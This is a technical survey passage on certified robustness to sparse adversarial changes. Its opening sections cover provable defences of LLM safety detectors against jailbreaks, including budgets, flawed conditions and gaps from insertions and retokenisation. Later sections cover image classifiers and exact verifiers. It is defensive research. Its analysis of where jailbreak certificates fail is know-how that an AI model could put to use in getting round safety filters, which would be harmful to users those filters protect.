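Language models read tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and recent certificates count changed tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies ablation to the user's part of a prompt, while the fixed instructions around it always stay visible. It assumes that the attacker can't alter those instructions. The base model is Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned to judge partly hidden requests. If p is the probability of the winning answer, "refuse" or "comply", and q that of the other, the paper's proof arrives at the standard condition

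p − q > 2Δ

The theorem and the algorithm, however, use p − q > 2Δ − 1, which is too weak. Suppose each copy shows seven of ten tokens, and the base model refuses unless one particular replacement token is visible. It always refuses the original request, so p = 1 and q = 0. After one change, 70% of the copies contain the new token and the vote flips. The published condition would still certify the original answer, because p − q = 1 is greater than 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

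The reported budgets are therefore invalid. The table compares them with the largest budgets that the correct condition allows for a perfect classifier. It also gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens visible | MMLU accuracy (%) | Reported median budget | Most the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2 | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6 | 24 | 3 |
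| 30% | 56.1 | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8 | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9 | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 68.3 | 1 | 0 |

The paper recommends showing the model 70% of the tokens, a setting at which it loses almost no accuracy. However, this setting gives no valid certificate for even one changed token. Certifying robustness to six changed tokens would reduce the model's accuracy on MMLU to near chance.

### Lowering the threshold

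Chen and colleagues get useful budgets from much lighter noise by giving up the majority vote. They certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to recognise harmful requests, and prove only that it keeps flagging a harmful request after k tokens change. The smoothed detector raises a flag if the flagged share of noisy copies reaches a threshold τ of 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. If masking keeps each token with probability κ, the share after the change is at least

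p − (1 − (1 − κ)^k)

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one changed token stays visible. In the main test κ was 0.9, so the detector received nine tokens in ten. The guaranteed share is therefore only 0.1^k, even with p = 1. This falls below the threshold at k = 5, so no request can have a certificate for more than four changed tokens.

On 50 short harmful requests, with a million copies of each, a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged a budget of 2.00 tokens with masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.82 with masking and 1.54 with replacement. Replacement can't do worse than masking at equal p, so Llama-3-8B's lower average with replacement must come from a lower p.

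Much larger budgets would make little sense for requests this short. Chen and colleagues estimated how many tokens someone would have to change in each request to remove its harmful meaning. The largest budget below this number averages 2.12 tokens. When they repeated each request three times, the average certificate with masking rose to 3.94, just under the limit of four.

The low threshold makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless request also triggers the detector if one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they say this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. In the settings they checked, raising the threshold to 0.1 or the usual 0.5 reduced the average budget to zero.

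Delattre and colleagues use the same threshold in their 2026 certificate for a safety model that reads a picture and its caption together. Their noise replaces tokens at random and adds independent Gaussian noise to the picture. Suppose the noisy captions fall into groups with probability a_i for the original caption and b_i for the changed one, while the picture changes by a length L. In each group, the worst classifier divides the noisy pictures with a flat boundary at

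s_i = L/(2σ) + (σ/L)(c − ln(b_i/a_i))

where c is the number that makes the sum of a_i Φ(s_i) equal to p. After both changes, the flagged share is at least the sum of b_i Φ(s_i − L/σ), and the certificate holds if this exceeds τ. If the caption stays the same, the formula reduces to the Gaussian one.

When any token of the caption could change, the average budget was 1.02 tokens for the text-only certificate and 0.33 for the joint one. Against tokens appended to the caption, the joint certificate averaged 3.07. These averages overstate robustness across the 400 test memes, because they cover only the 100 or so for which at least one method could prove any robustness.

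Heavier noise on the appended tokens raises the average budget but certifies fewer memes. When the noise replaced 10% of these tokens, 82% of the memes had certificates, with an average budget of 2.29 tokens. When it replaced all of them, the average budget was 8 tokens, but only 41% of the memes had certificates. The sample was probably small, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one seventeenth. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100 GPU. The noise also lowers the model's accuracy on unattacked inputs, and Delattre and colleagues trace most of this loss to the replaced tokens. Limiting the noise to the appended tokens leaves the original caption intact, whereas noise over the whole caption can change its meaning.

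### Changes that a substitution count leaves out

All these text budgets compare two inputs position by position. If someone inserts "honestly" at the start of "the film was good", every later word moves one place and no position matches. A certificate for three substitutions therefore doesn't cover this one-word insertion or the deletion of a word. The 2026 ablation framework lists insertions and deletions among the changes it covers, but its proof counts only positions where the tokens differ.

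Chen and colleagues handle added text by reserving space for it. They append 20 copies of a padding string to the request and certify changes to tokens within the part that the noise covers. On average, they certify 6.57 token substitutions with masking and 6.41 with replacement. These certificates assume a text of fixed length, so they don't cover an added passage of arbitrary length.

A budget counted in tokens may not cover even one misspelled word. Chen and colleagues note that an extra space can change how a model splits text into tokens, so a tiny edit may alter several tokens or shift the rest. Similarly, graph certificates cover changes to edges between existing nodes but not the addition of a new node, which adds a row and column to the table.

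## Certificates without random sampling: separate pixel groups, boxes and exact verification

Smoothing certificates depend on random samples, so each one takes thousands of model runs and can still be wrong. A vote needs no sampling if it has few enough voters to count them all. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) build such a vote, called feature partition aggregation, in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*.

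### One model for each group of pixels

The method divides the d pixels into T groups that don't overlap and trains a separate model for each group. Each model receives only its group's pixels, both in training and in use, and the ensemble returns the class with the most votes. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so an attacker who changes k pixels can alter at most k votes, whatever the new values are.

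Suppose T = 9 and the models cast six votes for cat, two for dog and one for bird. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order, here cat, dog, bird. Each vote that moves from cat to dog shrinks cat's lead by two. After two such changes the count is 4 to 4 and cat wins the tie, but after three it is 3 to 5. The certificate is therefore k = 2. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the certificate is

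k = ⌊(v₁ − v₂)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead has to be reduced by one before halving. With dog first in the order, the certificate in the example would be 1.

A unanimous vote has a lead of T, so k cannot exceed T/2. With nine models, the limit is 4. Certifying k pixels therefore requires at least 2k models, each of which sees on average at most 0.5/k of the image. For ablation with a perfect classifier, the largest visible share was about 0.69/k.

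### A second round of voting

In a plain count, a vote for a third class doesn't add to the winner's lead, even if the model that cast it scores the winner above the runner-up. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off rule, which they take from earlier work on poisoned training data. In the first round, every model votes for its highest-scoring class. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher.

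Suppose the nine models vote 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 2 for bird. A plain count certifies nothing, because one changed pixel could move a vote from cat to dog and make dog the winner. But if both bird models score cat above dog, cat wins the second round by 6 to 3, and one changed pixel can reduce this to 5 to 4 at worst.

The attacker could also try to keep cat out of the second round by moving one vote from cat to bird. That gives each class 3 votes, and cat still goes through because it comes first in the order. The attacker could instead move one vote from dog to bird, which makes bird cat's opponent in the second round. If six of the nine models originally scored cat above bird, cat still wins by at least 5 to 4. The run-off rule therefore certifies k = 1.

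The general certificate is the smallest number of changes that blocks all these routes, and most of it again comes from halving vote leads. Keeping the winner out of the second round is more complicated because two rivals have to overtake it. Let a and b be the winner's leads over these two rivals. Moving a vote from the winner to the first rival reduces a by 2 and b by 1, so the number of changes the winner can survive is

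N(a, b) = 1 + min{N(a − 2, b − 1), N(a − 1, b − 2)}

with N = 0 once a single further change could put both rivals ahead. The certificate uses the pair of rivals with the smallest N. The limit of T/2 still applies, because an attacker who controls more than half of the models decides the second round.

### Results on images and tables

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with ablation on two image datasets and two tables: Weather, used to predict temperatures from features such as date and location, and Ames, used to predict house prices. The improved ablation is the version by Jia and colleagues. The partition figures for images use the run-off rule.

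| Dataset | Features d | Models T | Limit on k | Median, partition | Median, improved ablation | Times faster to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 57 | 13 | 10 | 743 |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 235 |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3,134 |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1,082 |

The run-off rule matters on images. A plain count instead gives medians of 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, so on MNIST the partition would do slightly worse than improved ablation. At the settings in the table, the partition's standard accuracy is 2.3 points below ablation's on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points below on MNIST.

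The targets in Weather and Ames are numbers rather than classes, so the ensemble returns the median of its 21 predictions. An answer counts as correct if it is within 3°C of the true temperature for Weather, or within 15% of the true price for Ames. The median leaves this range only if at least 11 predictions are too high or at least 11 are too low. If four are too high and two are too low, the attacker has to push seven more above the range, so the certificate is k = 6.

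A sparse budget suits tables because their features have different units and no natural Euclidean length. But ablation needs many visible features to predict accurately. Its best setting for Weather left 45 of 128 features visible. At that setting, two changed features are both hidden in only 42% of the masked copies, so even a perfect base classifier could certify robustness to only one changed feature. On Ames, with 60 of 352 features visible, the limit is three changed features.

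Part of the gain on tables comes from the type of model. The partition method used gradient-boosted decision trees, which work well on tables, while ablation used linear models because its training on masked inputs generally rules out trees. When Hammoudeh and Lowd used linear models for both methods, the partition method still had a higher median and higher accuracy.

### Why fixed groups do better than random ones

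The formula doesn't explain the gain over ablation, because for the same vote shares, ablation certifies at least as many pixels as a plain partition vote. Suppose both methods show each voter e = d/T pixels. An attacker who changes k pixels can alter a share k/T of the partition's votes. Ablation's Δ is at most ke/d = k/T, and it is smaller whenever some masked copies contain two or more changed pixels.

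The partition has to make up for this with more accurate votes and the second round. On CIFAR-10, each of its models receives only about nine pixels, while the best ablation setting keeps 15. But each model has to learn only one fixed set of positions, whereas the ablation network has to handle a new random selection every time. The partition also sets missing pixels to 0 instead of using a special marker, since their positions never change for a given model.

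The choice of groups makes a large difference on images. Hammoudeh and Lowd give every T-th pixel to the same model, so each model gets a coarse view of the whole picture. This raises certified accuracy over random groups by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, so evenly spaced pixels carry more information. On the tables, whose columns have no spatial order, fixed patterns had no consistent advantage over random groups.

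The groups could also overlap, but then finding the largest valid certificate is NP-hard in general. In the paper's tests, overlapping groups did slightly better than random separate groups but often worse than the regular pattern.

Certification is fast because a prediction takes only T model runs, fewer than 200 in most settings, while improved ablation uses 100,000. On CIFAR-10, that means 7.3 milliseconds per image instead of 5.4 seconds. Training the 115 small networks takes about ten times as long as training the single ablation network, although they can all train in parallel. On tabular data, the trees train much faster than the ablation models. Hammoudeh and Lowd didn't test ImageNet, citing the large amount of computation needed to train ensembles on it.

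### Protection against altered training data

Each model trains only on its own group, so the guarantee also covers the training data. Suppose a hundred sensors each supply one column of a table and an attacker controls two of them. The attacker can falsify both columns in every training row and every later input. At most two models receive the false values, so at most two votes change.

The certificate therefore covers any k features that the attacker changes in the training data, in the input or in both, and a feature changed in both places counts once. An ablation certificate covers only the input, because its single network learns from all the features. On CIFAR-10 with 180 models, 41.0% of test images are classified correctly and certified against changes to 25 pixels. This certificate holds even if an attacker changes the same 25 pixels in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million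 pixels in total.

The budget counts positions across the whole training set, so some small attacks use up much of it. An attacker who alters one pixel in each of 115 training images, choosing each position from a different group, can affect all 115 models. Inserting a single false image can also affect every model. The main certificate assumes that training labels are correct, though the paper extends it to altered labels.

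The guarantee also requires that the same data always produce the same model, since otherwise a different random seed could change a vote. Preprocessing must also keep the groups separate. For example, if each image were first rescaled by its average brightness, one changed pixel could affect every model.

### Choosing the nearest box

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, which classifies images without a vote. Box-NN stores a set of labelled boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, and the classifier returns the label of the nearest box.

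The table compares the five-pixel image with a cat box and a dog box.

| Pixel | Value | Cat box | Dog box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

All five pixels are inside the cat box, so its distance is 0. Only the fifth is inside the dog box, so its distance is 4. Changing a pixel moves each distance by at most 1, so their difference shrinks by at most 2. After one change the difference is at least 2, but changing the first two pixels to 0.8 and 0.2 makes both distances 2. The certificate is therefore k = 1.

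With many boxes, the margin is the distance to the nearest box with a different label minus the distance to the nearest box overall. The answer can't change if k is less than half the margin. The calculation takes one pass over the pixels for each box and uses no randomness.

Learning good boxes is the hard part. Pal and colleagues start with boxes that extend 0.1 to either side of randomly chosen training images, then adjust the limits by gradient descent. Gradient descent can't use the number of pixels outside a box, because that number stays constant until a pixel crosses a limit, so during training they measure how far each pixel lies outside its limits instead. They also let every box have some influence on the result, not just the nearest ones. The final classifier uses the exact count, so these approximations don't weaken the proof.

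Box-NN's reported median certified budget on MNIST is 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the partition with run-off, 10 for improved ablation and 8 for the original ablation. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small greyscale pictures of clothing, its median is 22, compared with 16 for the original ablation. Pal and colleagues give no Fashion-MNIST figures for the partition or improved ablation. At small k, other methods certify more images than Box-NN.

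The two medians may each be one pixel too high. The theorem requires k to be strictly less than half the margin, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images where k equals half the margin. In that case, k changes can produce a tie, as the five-pixel example shows. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the correct medians could be 12 and 21, and Box-NN would not beat the partition on MNIST.

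Pal and colleagues say the boxes become harder to learn on more complicated datasets, and report no results for CIFAR-10. A box limits the value at each pixel position, so an object that appears elsewhere in the picture, or in another colour, tends to need a new box. MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes suit the method unusually well because they are centred and have plain backgrounds.

### What sparse robustness implies about the data

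Box-NN grew out of a theorem about where the images of a class must lie. The set of all greyscale images with d pixels is a cube of volume 1. Suppose a classifier's error rate is at most δ even when an attacker may change k pixels. Pal and colleagues prove that for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its images lies in a region with a volume of at most

C · exp(−k²/d), with C = 1/(1 − V)

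where V is the volume of the region in which the classifier returns that class.

The proof uses Michel Talagrand's result that, for any set B in the cube, the images that differ from every member of B in at least k pixels fill a volume of at most exp(−k²/d) divided by the volume of B. The proof takes B to be all the images that the classifier assigns to other classes. An image of the class is safe only if it differs from every member of B in more than k pixels. The safe images therefore fill a limited volume, yet they have to include nearly all real images of the class.

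For MNIST, with d = 784 and k = 13, exp(−k²/d) is still 0.81. C is at least 1, so the theorem allows the safe images to fill at least 81% of the cube. This bound adds nothing at this k. The safe images lie inside the region where the classifier returns their class, so their volume is already at most V. The theorem improves on this only if exp(−k²/d) is less than V(1 − V), which is never more than one quarter. For 784 pixels, that requires k to be at least 33, so the Fashion-MNIST median of 22 is also too small.

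Conversely, a second theorem gives conditions on the data that guarantee a robust classifier exists. Suppose each class has a region containing at least a share 1 − δ of its images, and at most a share γ of any class's images can be moved into another class's region by changing 2k or fewer pixels. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ against k changes. It assigns to each class the images within k changes of that class's region, except those also within k changes of another class's region.

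This theorem explains the design of Box-NN, which uses boxes because the distance to a region of arbitrary shape is hard to compute. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the regions or establish whether the classes in a real dataset are far enough apart.

Pal and colleagues also use their theory to answer an earlier impossibility result, under which most images must have a successful attack within k changes. That result's lower bound on the share of vulnerable images depends on how densely a class's images are packed. If they are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

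### Checking every choice of pixels

The partition method and Box-NN both replace the classifier. Exact verification leaves an existing network, and so its standard accuracy, unchanged and determines, one image at a time, whether any change to k pixels could alter the network's answer.

The allowed set has C(d, k) flat pieces, or about 1.56 × 10¹⁰ for MNIST at k = 4 and 2.4 × 10¹² at k = 5. Each piece is a box, and fast programs for verifying boxes already exist. They replace each nonlinear step of the network with linear upper and lower bounds and carry these bounds through the layers. These programs never prove a false statement, though they may fail to prove a true one.

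*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of checks by testing larger sets of pixels, called blocks. If no change to a block of 34 pixels can alter the answer, then no change to any four of them can either, so one check covers all 46,376 ways to choose four pixels from the block. The verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them.

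For example, the blocks 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137 cover seven pixels at k = 2, where 124 means pixels 1, 2 and 4. Each of the 21 pairs of pixels lies in exactly one block, so seven checks replace 21.

Good designs of this kind exist only for special numbers of pixels. Shapira and colleagues therefore take a much larger design and delete all but 784 randomly chosen points. Every set of k remaining points still lies in a block, although the blocks have different sizes. In one run at k = 4, the large design had 292,561 points and the same number of blocks, each with 12,720 points. After the deletion, the blocks contained an average of 784 × 12,720 / 292,561 ≈ 34 pixels.

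Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but a larger share of them fail. In the same run, the program could prove 94% of blocks with 34 pixels and 66% of blocks with 41. A design with 41 pixels per block would have had only 137,561 blocks, but the verifier predicted it would take 28 minutes in total, compared with 21 minutes for the smaller blocks.

When a check fails, the verifier covers the block with smaller blocks and tries again. If it gets down to single sets of k pixels, it calls a slower program that gives an exact answer, so with enough time the procedure always ends in a proof or a successful attack. The run described above took 659,326 checks and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics cards, without using the slower program. At the same speed, checking all 1.56 × 10¹⁰ sets one by one would have taken about a year.

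CoVerD, by Shapira and colleagues, verified robust images 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, at k = 4 and 5.1 times faster at k = 5. Calzone also used covering designs, but with far more blocks.

### A bound made for sparse changes

CoVerD's box checks let all the pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only k of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen remove this excess. The set of inputs with at most k changed pixels isn't convex, so they first describe its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

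For each pixel, they divide the distance it has moved by the distance from its original value to the end of its range in that direction. This share is 0 for an unchanged pixel and 1 for a pixel pushed to black or white. They prove that the convex hull consists of exactly those images within the allowed range whose shares add up to at most k.

For the five-pixel image (0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.0, 0.7) and k = 2, the convex hull includes the unreachable halfway point from the first section, (0.6, 0.45, 0.25, 0.5, 0.7). Each of its first four pixels has moved half the possible distance, so the shares add to 2.

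Verification programs need the lowest value that a linear function can take on the allowed set, which is the same for the set and its convex hull. To find it, a program computes the largest drop in the function that changing each pixel alone can cause, then subtracts the k largest of these drops from the function's value at the original image. For colour images, it adds up the drops from each pixel's three channels before selecting the k largest.

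Suppose the lead of the correct class over another class is

2.7 + x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ + 3x₄ − x₅

In the five-pixel image, the correct class leads by 3. The five pixels can lower this lead by at most 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 0 and 0.3 respectively. Changing two pixels can therefore lower it by at most 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.8, so the correct class stays ahead by at least 0.2. A box check would subtract all five drops, a total of 3.3, and fail to certify the image.

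A simpler convex shape drops the limits on each pixel's range and keeps only the rule that the shares add up to at most k. For large images, its volume is almost the same as the convex hull's. But its bound subtracts k times the largest drop, here 3.6, and also fails. In tests with k above 4, this bound did worse than the box check, so a small volume doesn't guarantee a good bound.

Others had proposed the bound with the k largest drops for greyscale images with values from 0 to 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extend it to colour and other ranges and prove that it is exact for linear functions. Real networks aren't linear, and the errors from their nonlinear steps build up from layer to layer. When they applied the bound to whole images at k = 1, it verified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network. It verified between 0% and 61% of the robust images for four convolutional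 MNIST networks, and none for the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The bound is much more useful inside a covering design, where most pixels stay fixed. It lets the verifier prove robustness for larger blocks of pixels, so the design needs fewer blocks. On CoVerD's hardest tests, this made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. For one MNIST image at k = 6, CoVerD reached its five-hour limit in all three runs, while the new version finished in one to two hours.

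### Which networks and budgets exact verifiers can handle

The newest verifier, from *FocusBranch*, can also start without any blocks. It applies the bound to the whole image and, if this fails, splits the problem into one case for each pixel that the attacker might change. In each case, the bound adds that pixel's drop to the k − 1 largest drops among the other pixels.

In the five-pixel example, the case where pixel 4 is changed leaves a lead of 3 − 0 − 1.8 = 1.2, compared with 0.2 for the whole problem. For an MNIST image at k = 5, proving the case for one pixel covers all of the roughly 1.55 × 10¹⁰ five-pixel sets that include it. If the proof fails, the verifier fixes a second changed pixel, then more if needed. It can also use covering designs, and it tests a sample of cases for each image to predict which plan will be fastest.

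The paper compares this verifier with the one by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen on 13 networks, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image (an hour for the largest network). The second column counts correctly classified images for which no attack changing at most k pixels was known. Each figure is the total across all networks tested at that k.

| k | Images without a known attack | Proved by the 2026 verifier | Proved by the 2025 verifier |
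|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

These networks are tiny by current standards. Eleven of them have between 384 and 4,504 neurons and classify MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images. The largest, an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, and the only CIFAR-10 network, with 4,852, were tested only at k = 3 and on ten images each. The verifier proved eight of nine candidates for the large MNIST network and four of five for the CIFAR-10 network. Nobody has verified an ImageNet network this way, whereas ablation achieves a median certified radius of 16 pixels on ImageNet.

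The work also grows quickly with k on the CIFAR-10 network. The network classifies 70 of the first 100 test images correctly, and exact verification proved 61 of them robust to any change of one pixel. At k = 3, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested ten images and proved five of them robust, taking between 25 minutes and 2.6 hours per image on eight graphics cards. The partition certifies a CIFAR-10 image in milliseconds, so exact verification is better suited to auditing a network than to certifying answers on demand.

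For small networks, median certified budgets can be compared with those of the other methods. One convolutional MNIST network classified 94 of 100 images correctly, and the 2026 verifier proved 55 of them robust at k = 6, so the network's median certified budget on this sample is at least 6. That is not far below the original ablation's 8, and this approach needs no vote or masked input.

On Fashion-MNIST the gap is much wider. For one network, the verifier proved 58 of 100 images robust at k = 4. At k = 5, only 49 were correctly classified and had no known attack, so the median certified k is exactly 4, compared with 16 for ablation and about 22 for Box-NN. A better verifier could not raise the network's median, because the network itself is less robust. Certifying a larger budget requires a different classifier.

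## How standard accuracy falls as the certified budget grows

Classifiers built to certify large budgets get more unattacked images wrong. Randomized ablation and feature partition aggregation both lose accuracy because each vote depends on only a few pixels. The votes are limited in this way because the proof excludes every vote that depends on a changed pixel, and a prediction can be certified only if more than half of the votes depend on none of the k changed pixels.

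This limit applies to any arrangement of the votes. Suppose each vote uses e of the image's d pixels, chosen in any way. If k changed pixels fall at random, a vote avoids them all with probability C(d − k, e)/C(d, e). Random placements therefore spoil, on average, the same share Δ of the votes as in ablation, and the attacker can always find a placement that spoils at least that share. Even if every vote is correct, e can be at most about 0.69d/k in ablation and 0.5d/k in partition voting, so in both methods doubling the budget halves the number of pixels each vote can use.

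### Accuracy and median budget under ablation

The table shows how standard accuracy and the median certified budget change with e. Levine and Feizi measured the accuracies and the first column of medians, using the rule that the winning class needs a proven majority. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments with the certificate of Jia and colleagues, which compares the winner with the runner-up. Their runs supply the second column of medians and the whole CIFAR-10 row for e = 10. The last column gives the largest budget that a perfect base classifier could certify.

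| Dataset | Visible pixels e | Standard accuracy (%) | Median, simple rule | Median, improved rule | Limit on k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 25 | 93.1 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| MNIST | 10 | 74.9 | 0 | 6 | 52 |
| MNIST | 5 | 32.3 | none | none | 101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4 | 6 | 9 | 27 |
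| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 62.7 | 0 | 10 | 68 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5 | 11 | – | 17 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0 | 16 | – | 34 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8 | 0 | – | 69 |

Undefended networks correctly classify 99.1% of MNIST digits, 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.2% of ImageNet photographs. On MNIST, certifying the first few pixels barely lowers accuracy. Reducing the number of visible pixels from 100 to 45 lowers accuracy by two points and doubles the median certified budget. Below 25 visible pixels, accuracy drops steeply.

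On CIFAR-10, by contrast, even a median certified budget of 4 lowers accuracy by about eight points. Levine and Feizi explain that the images are both complex and low in resolution, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the class. On ImageNet, the largest loss comes at the start. Accuracy is almost 14 points below the undefended network's at e = 2,000, but halving e lowers it by only 1.5 points more.

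The medians rise and then fall as e shrinks because, with fewer visible pixels, each changed pixel spoils fewer votes but the correct class also starts with fewer. On MNIST with 45 visible pixels, at least half of the digits have a certificate for eight pixels under the simple rule, and fewer than half have one for nine. The correct class must therefore get between 88% and 91% of the votes on the median digit. That range falls to 65% to 68% with 25 visible pixels, and to 50% to 51% with 10.

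An attacker has to bring the correct class's share of the votes down to one half. Between e = 45 and e = 25, the share of votes that changing one pixel can affect falls by 44%, from 5.7% to 3.2%. But the correct class's surplus above one half falls by more than half, from about 40 points to about 17, so the median certified budget falls from 8 pixels to 5. Standard accuracy falls by less than four points over the same range, because the correct class can win the vote by any margin.

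The simple rule causes part of the fall, because the correct class often leads without a majority when very few pixels are visible. On CIFAR-10 with 10 visible pixels, the simple rule gives a median of 0 and the improved rule gives 10. The median still rises and falls with the improved rule, but it peaks at 25 visible pixels on MNIST and at 10 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

Gaussian smoothing behaves similarly. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that the average certified radius grows with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then shrinks. It explains that if the classifier assigns only a narrow region of inputs to a class, most noisy copies fall outside that region, and with enough noise the class never wins the vote.

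### Partition voting loses less accuracy on CIFAR-10

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested both methods at many settings on CIFAR-10. For each median budget, the table gives the highest standard accuracy among the settings that reached that budget. The ablation results use the improved rule, and the partition results use the run-off rule.

| Median certified budget | Ablation accuracy (%) | Visible pixels e | Partition accuracy (%) | Models T |
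|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.6 | 250 | 91.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 84.1 | 150 | 86.2 | 10 |
| 7 | 78.1 | 75 | 81.4 | 20 |
| 8 | 72.8 | 50 | 78.6 | 25 |
| 10 | 64.7 | 15 | 75.0 | 40 |
| 11 | not reached | – | 70.3 | 55 |
| 12 | not reached | – | 66.6 | 85 |
| 13 | not reached | – | 62.4 | 115 |

The partition is two or three points more accurate than ablation at small budgets and ten points more accurate at a median of 10 certified pixels. Raising the median from 7 to 10 lowers ablation's accuracy by more than 13 points and the partition's by about six.

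Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend comparing settings where T is close to d/e, so that each vote uses about the same number of pixels. This separates the effect of the fixed groups from the effect of the number of pixels. With 40 models, each model sees about 26 pixels, and the ensemble reaches 75.0% accuracy and a median of 10. Ablation with 25 visible pixels reaches 68.1% accuracy and a median of 9. Most of the partition's advantage at this setting is in accuracy.

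On MNIST, ablation is slightly more accurate than the partition at small budgets. At a median certified budget of 8, ablation has 97.4% accuracy and the partition has 96.5%. At a median of 10, the partition is more accurate, with 96.1% compared with 93.1% for ablation.

The partition's accuracy doesn't fall perfectly smoothly as T grows, because the regular pattern of pixels works better for some values of T than others. If T equals the image width, for example, giving every T-th pixel to the same model leaves each model with a single column. Hammoudeh and Lowd left such settings out of their detailed tables of medians.

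On tabular data, certifying even a few features lowers accuracy considerably. One model given all 128 Weather features predicts 92.7% of temperatures to within 3°C. Partitioning the features among several models lowers accuracy to 85.3% at a median of 2 certified features, 82.5% at 3 and 76.1% at 4. Ablation lowers it to 75.2% at a median of 1. When the partition uses 51 models, each with two or three features, its accuracy falls to 55.3% and its median to 1.

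### How much information each vote receives

A rough calculation compares Gaussian noise with ablation when both target the same k. It treats every pixel as independent of its neighbours, which greatly overstates the information in a real image. Suppose the image is grey, with 256 brightness levels and a pixel standard deviation of 0.25.

In ablation, each visible pixel delivers up to 8 bits. For a top-class probability p, the number of visible pixels can be about d·ln(1/(1.5 − p))/k, so a vote receives at most

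8d · ln(1/(1.5 − p)) / k bits

With Gaussian noise, every pixel stays visible, but the noise drowns most of its value. A standard result of information theory limits what one noisy pixel can deliver to ½·log₂(1 + 0.25²/σ²) bits. Certifying k grey pixels requires σ to be at least √k/Φ⁻¹(p). Once k is more than a few pixels, the total is therefore about

0.045d · Φ⁻¹(p)² / k bits

Both amounts shrink as 1/k, so their ratio depends only on p.

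| Top-class probability p | Ablation, bits | Gaussian noise, bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 d/k | 0.07 d/k | 55 |
| 0.99 | 5.4 d/k | 0.24 d/k | 22 |
| All 100,000 copies agree | 5.5 d/k | 0.65 d/k | 8 |

The ratios are three times as large for colour images, because each visible pixel provides three values and Gaussian noise has to cover three changed values for each changed pixel.

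For a grey 224 × 224 image with k = 16 and p = 0.99, ablation provides about 16,500 bits per vote and Gaussian noise about 760. Redundancy between pixels narrows this gap. In the extreme case where each 16 × 16 block has uniform brightness, an ablated copy shows about ten pixels per block, but together they provide only 8 bits, the same as one pixel. Averaging the block's 256 noisy values reduces the noise from 1.72 to 0.11, which leaves about 1.3 bits, so the ratio falls to about 6. Real photographs lie between uniform blocks and independent pixels.

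### At the largest budgets, a constant answer does as well

A classifier that gives every image the same label has a valid certificate for any k, because no change to the image affects its output. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its certified accuracy is 10% at every k. Any useful certificate has to beat this baseline, which Hammoudeh and Lowd include in their comparison of budgets up to 130 pixels.

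The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each k, again with the run-off and improved rules. The standard accuracy of each setting is in brackets.

| k | Partition (%) | Ablation (%) | Constant answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50.0 (62.4) | 47.5 (61.7) | 10 |
| 26 | 38.4 (53.5) | 35.8 (57.8) | 10 |
| 52 | 27.6 (44.6) | 21.2 (38.7) | 10 |
| 78 | 20.6 (44.6) | 14.9 (38.7) | 10 |
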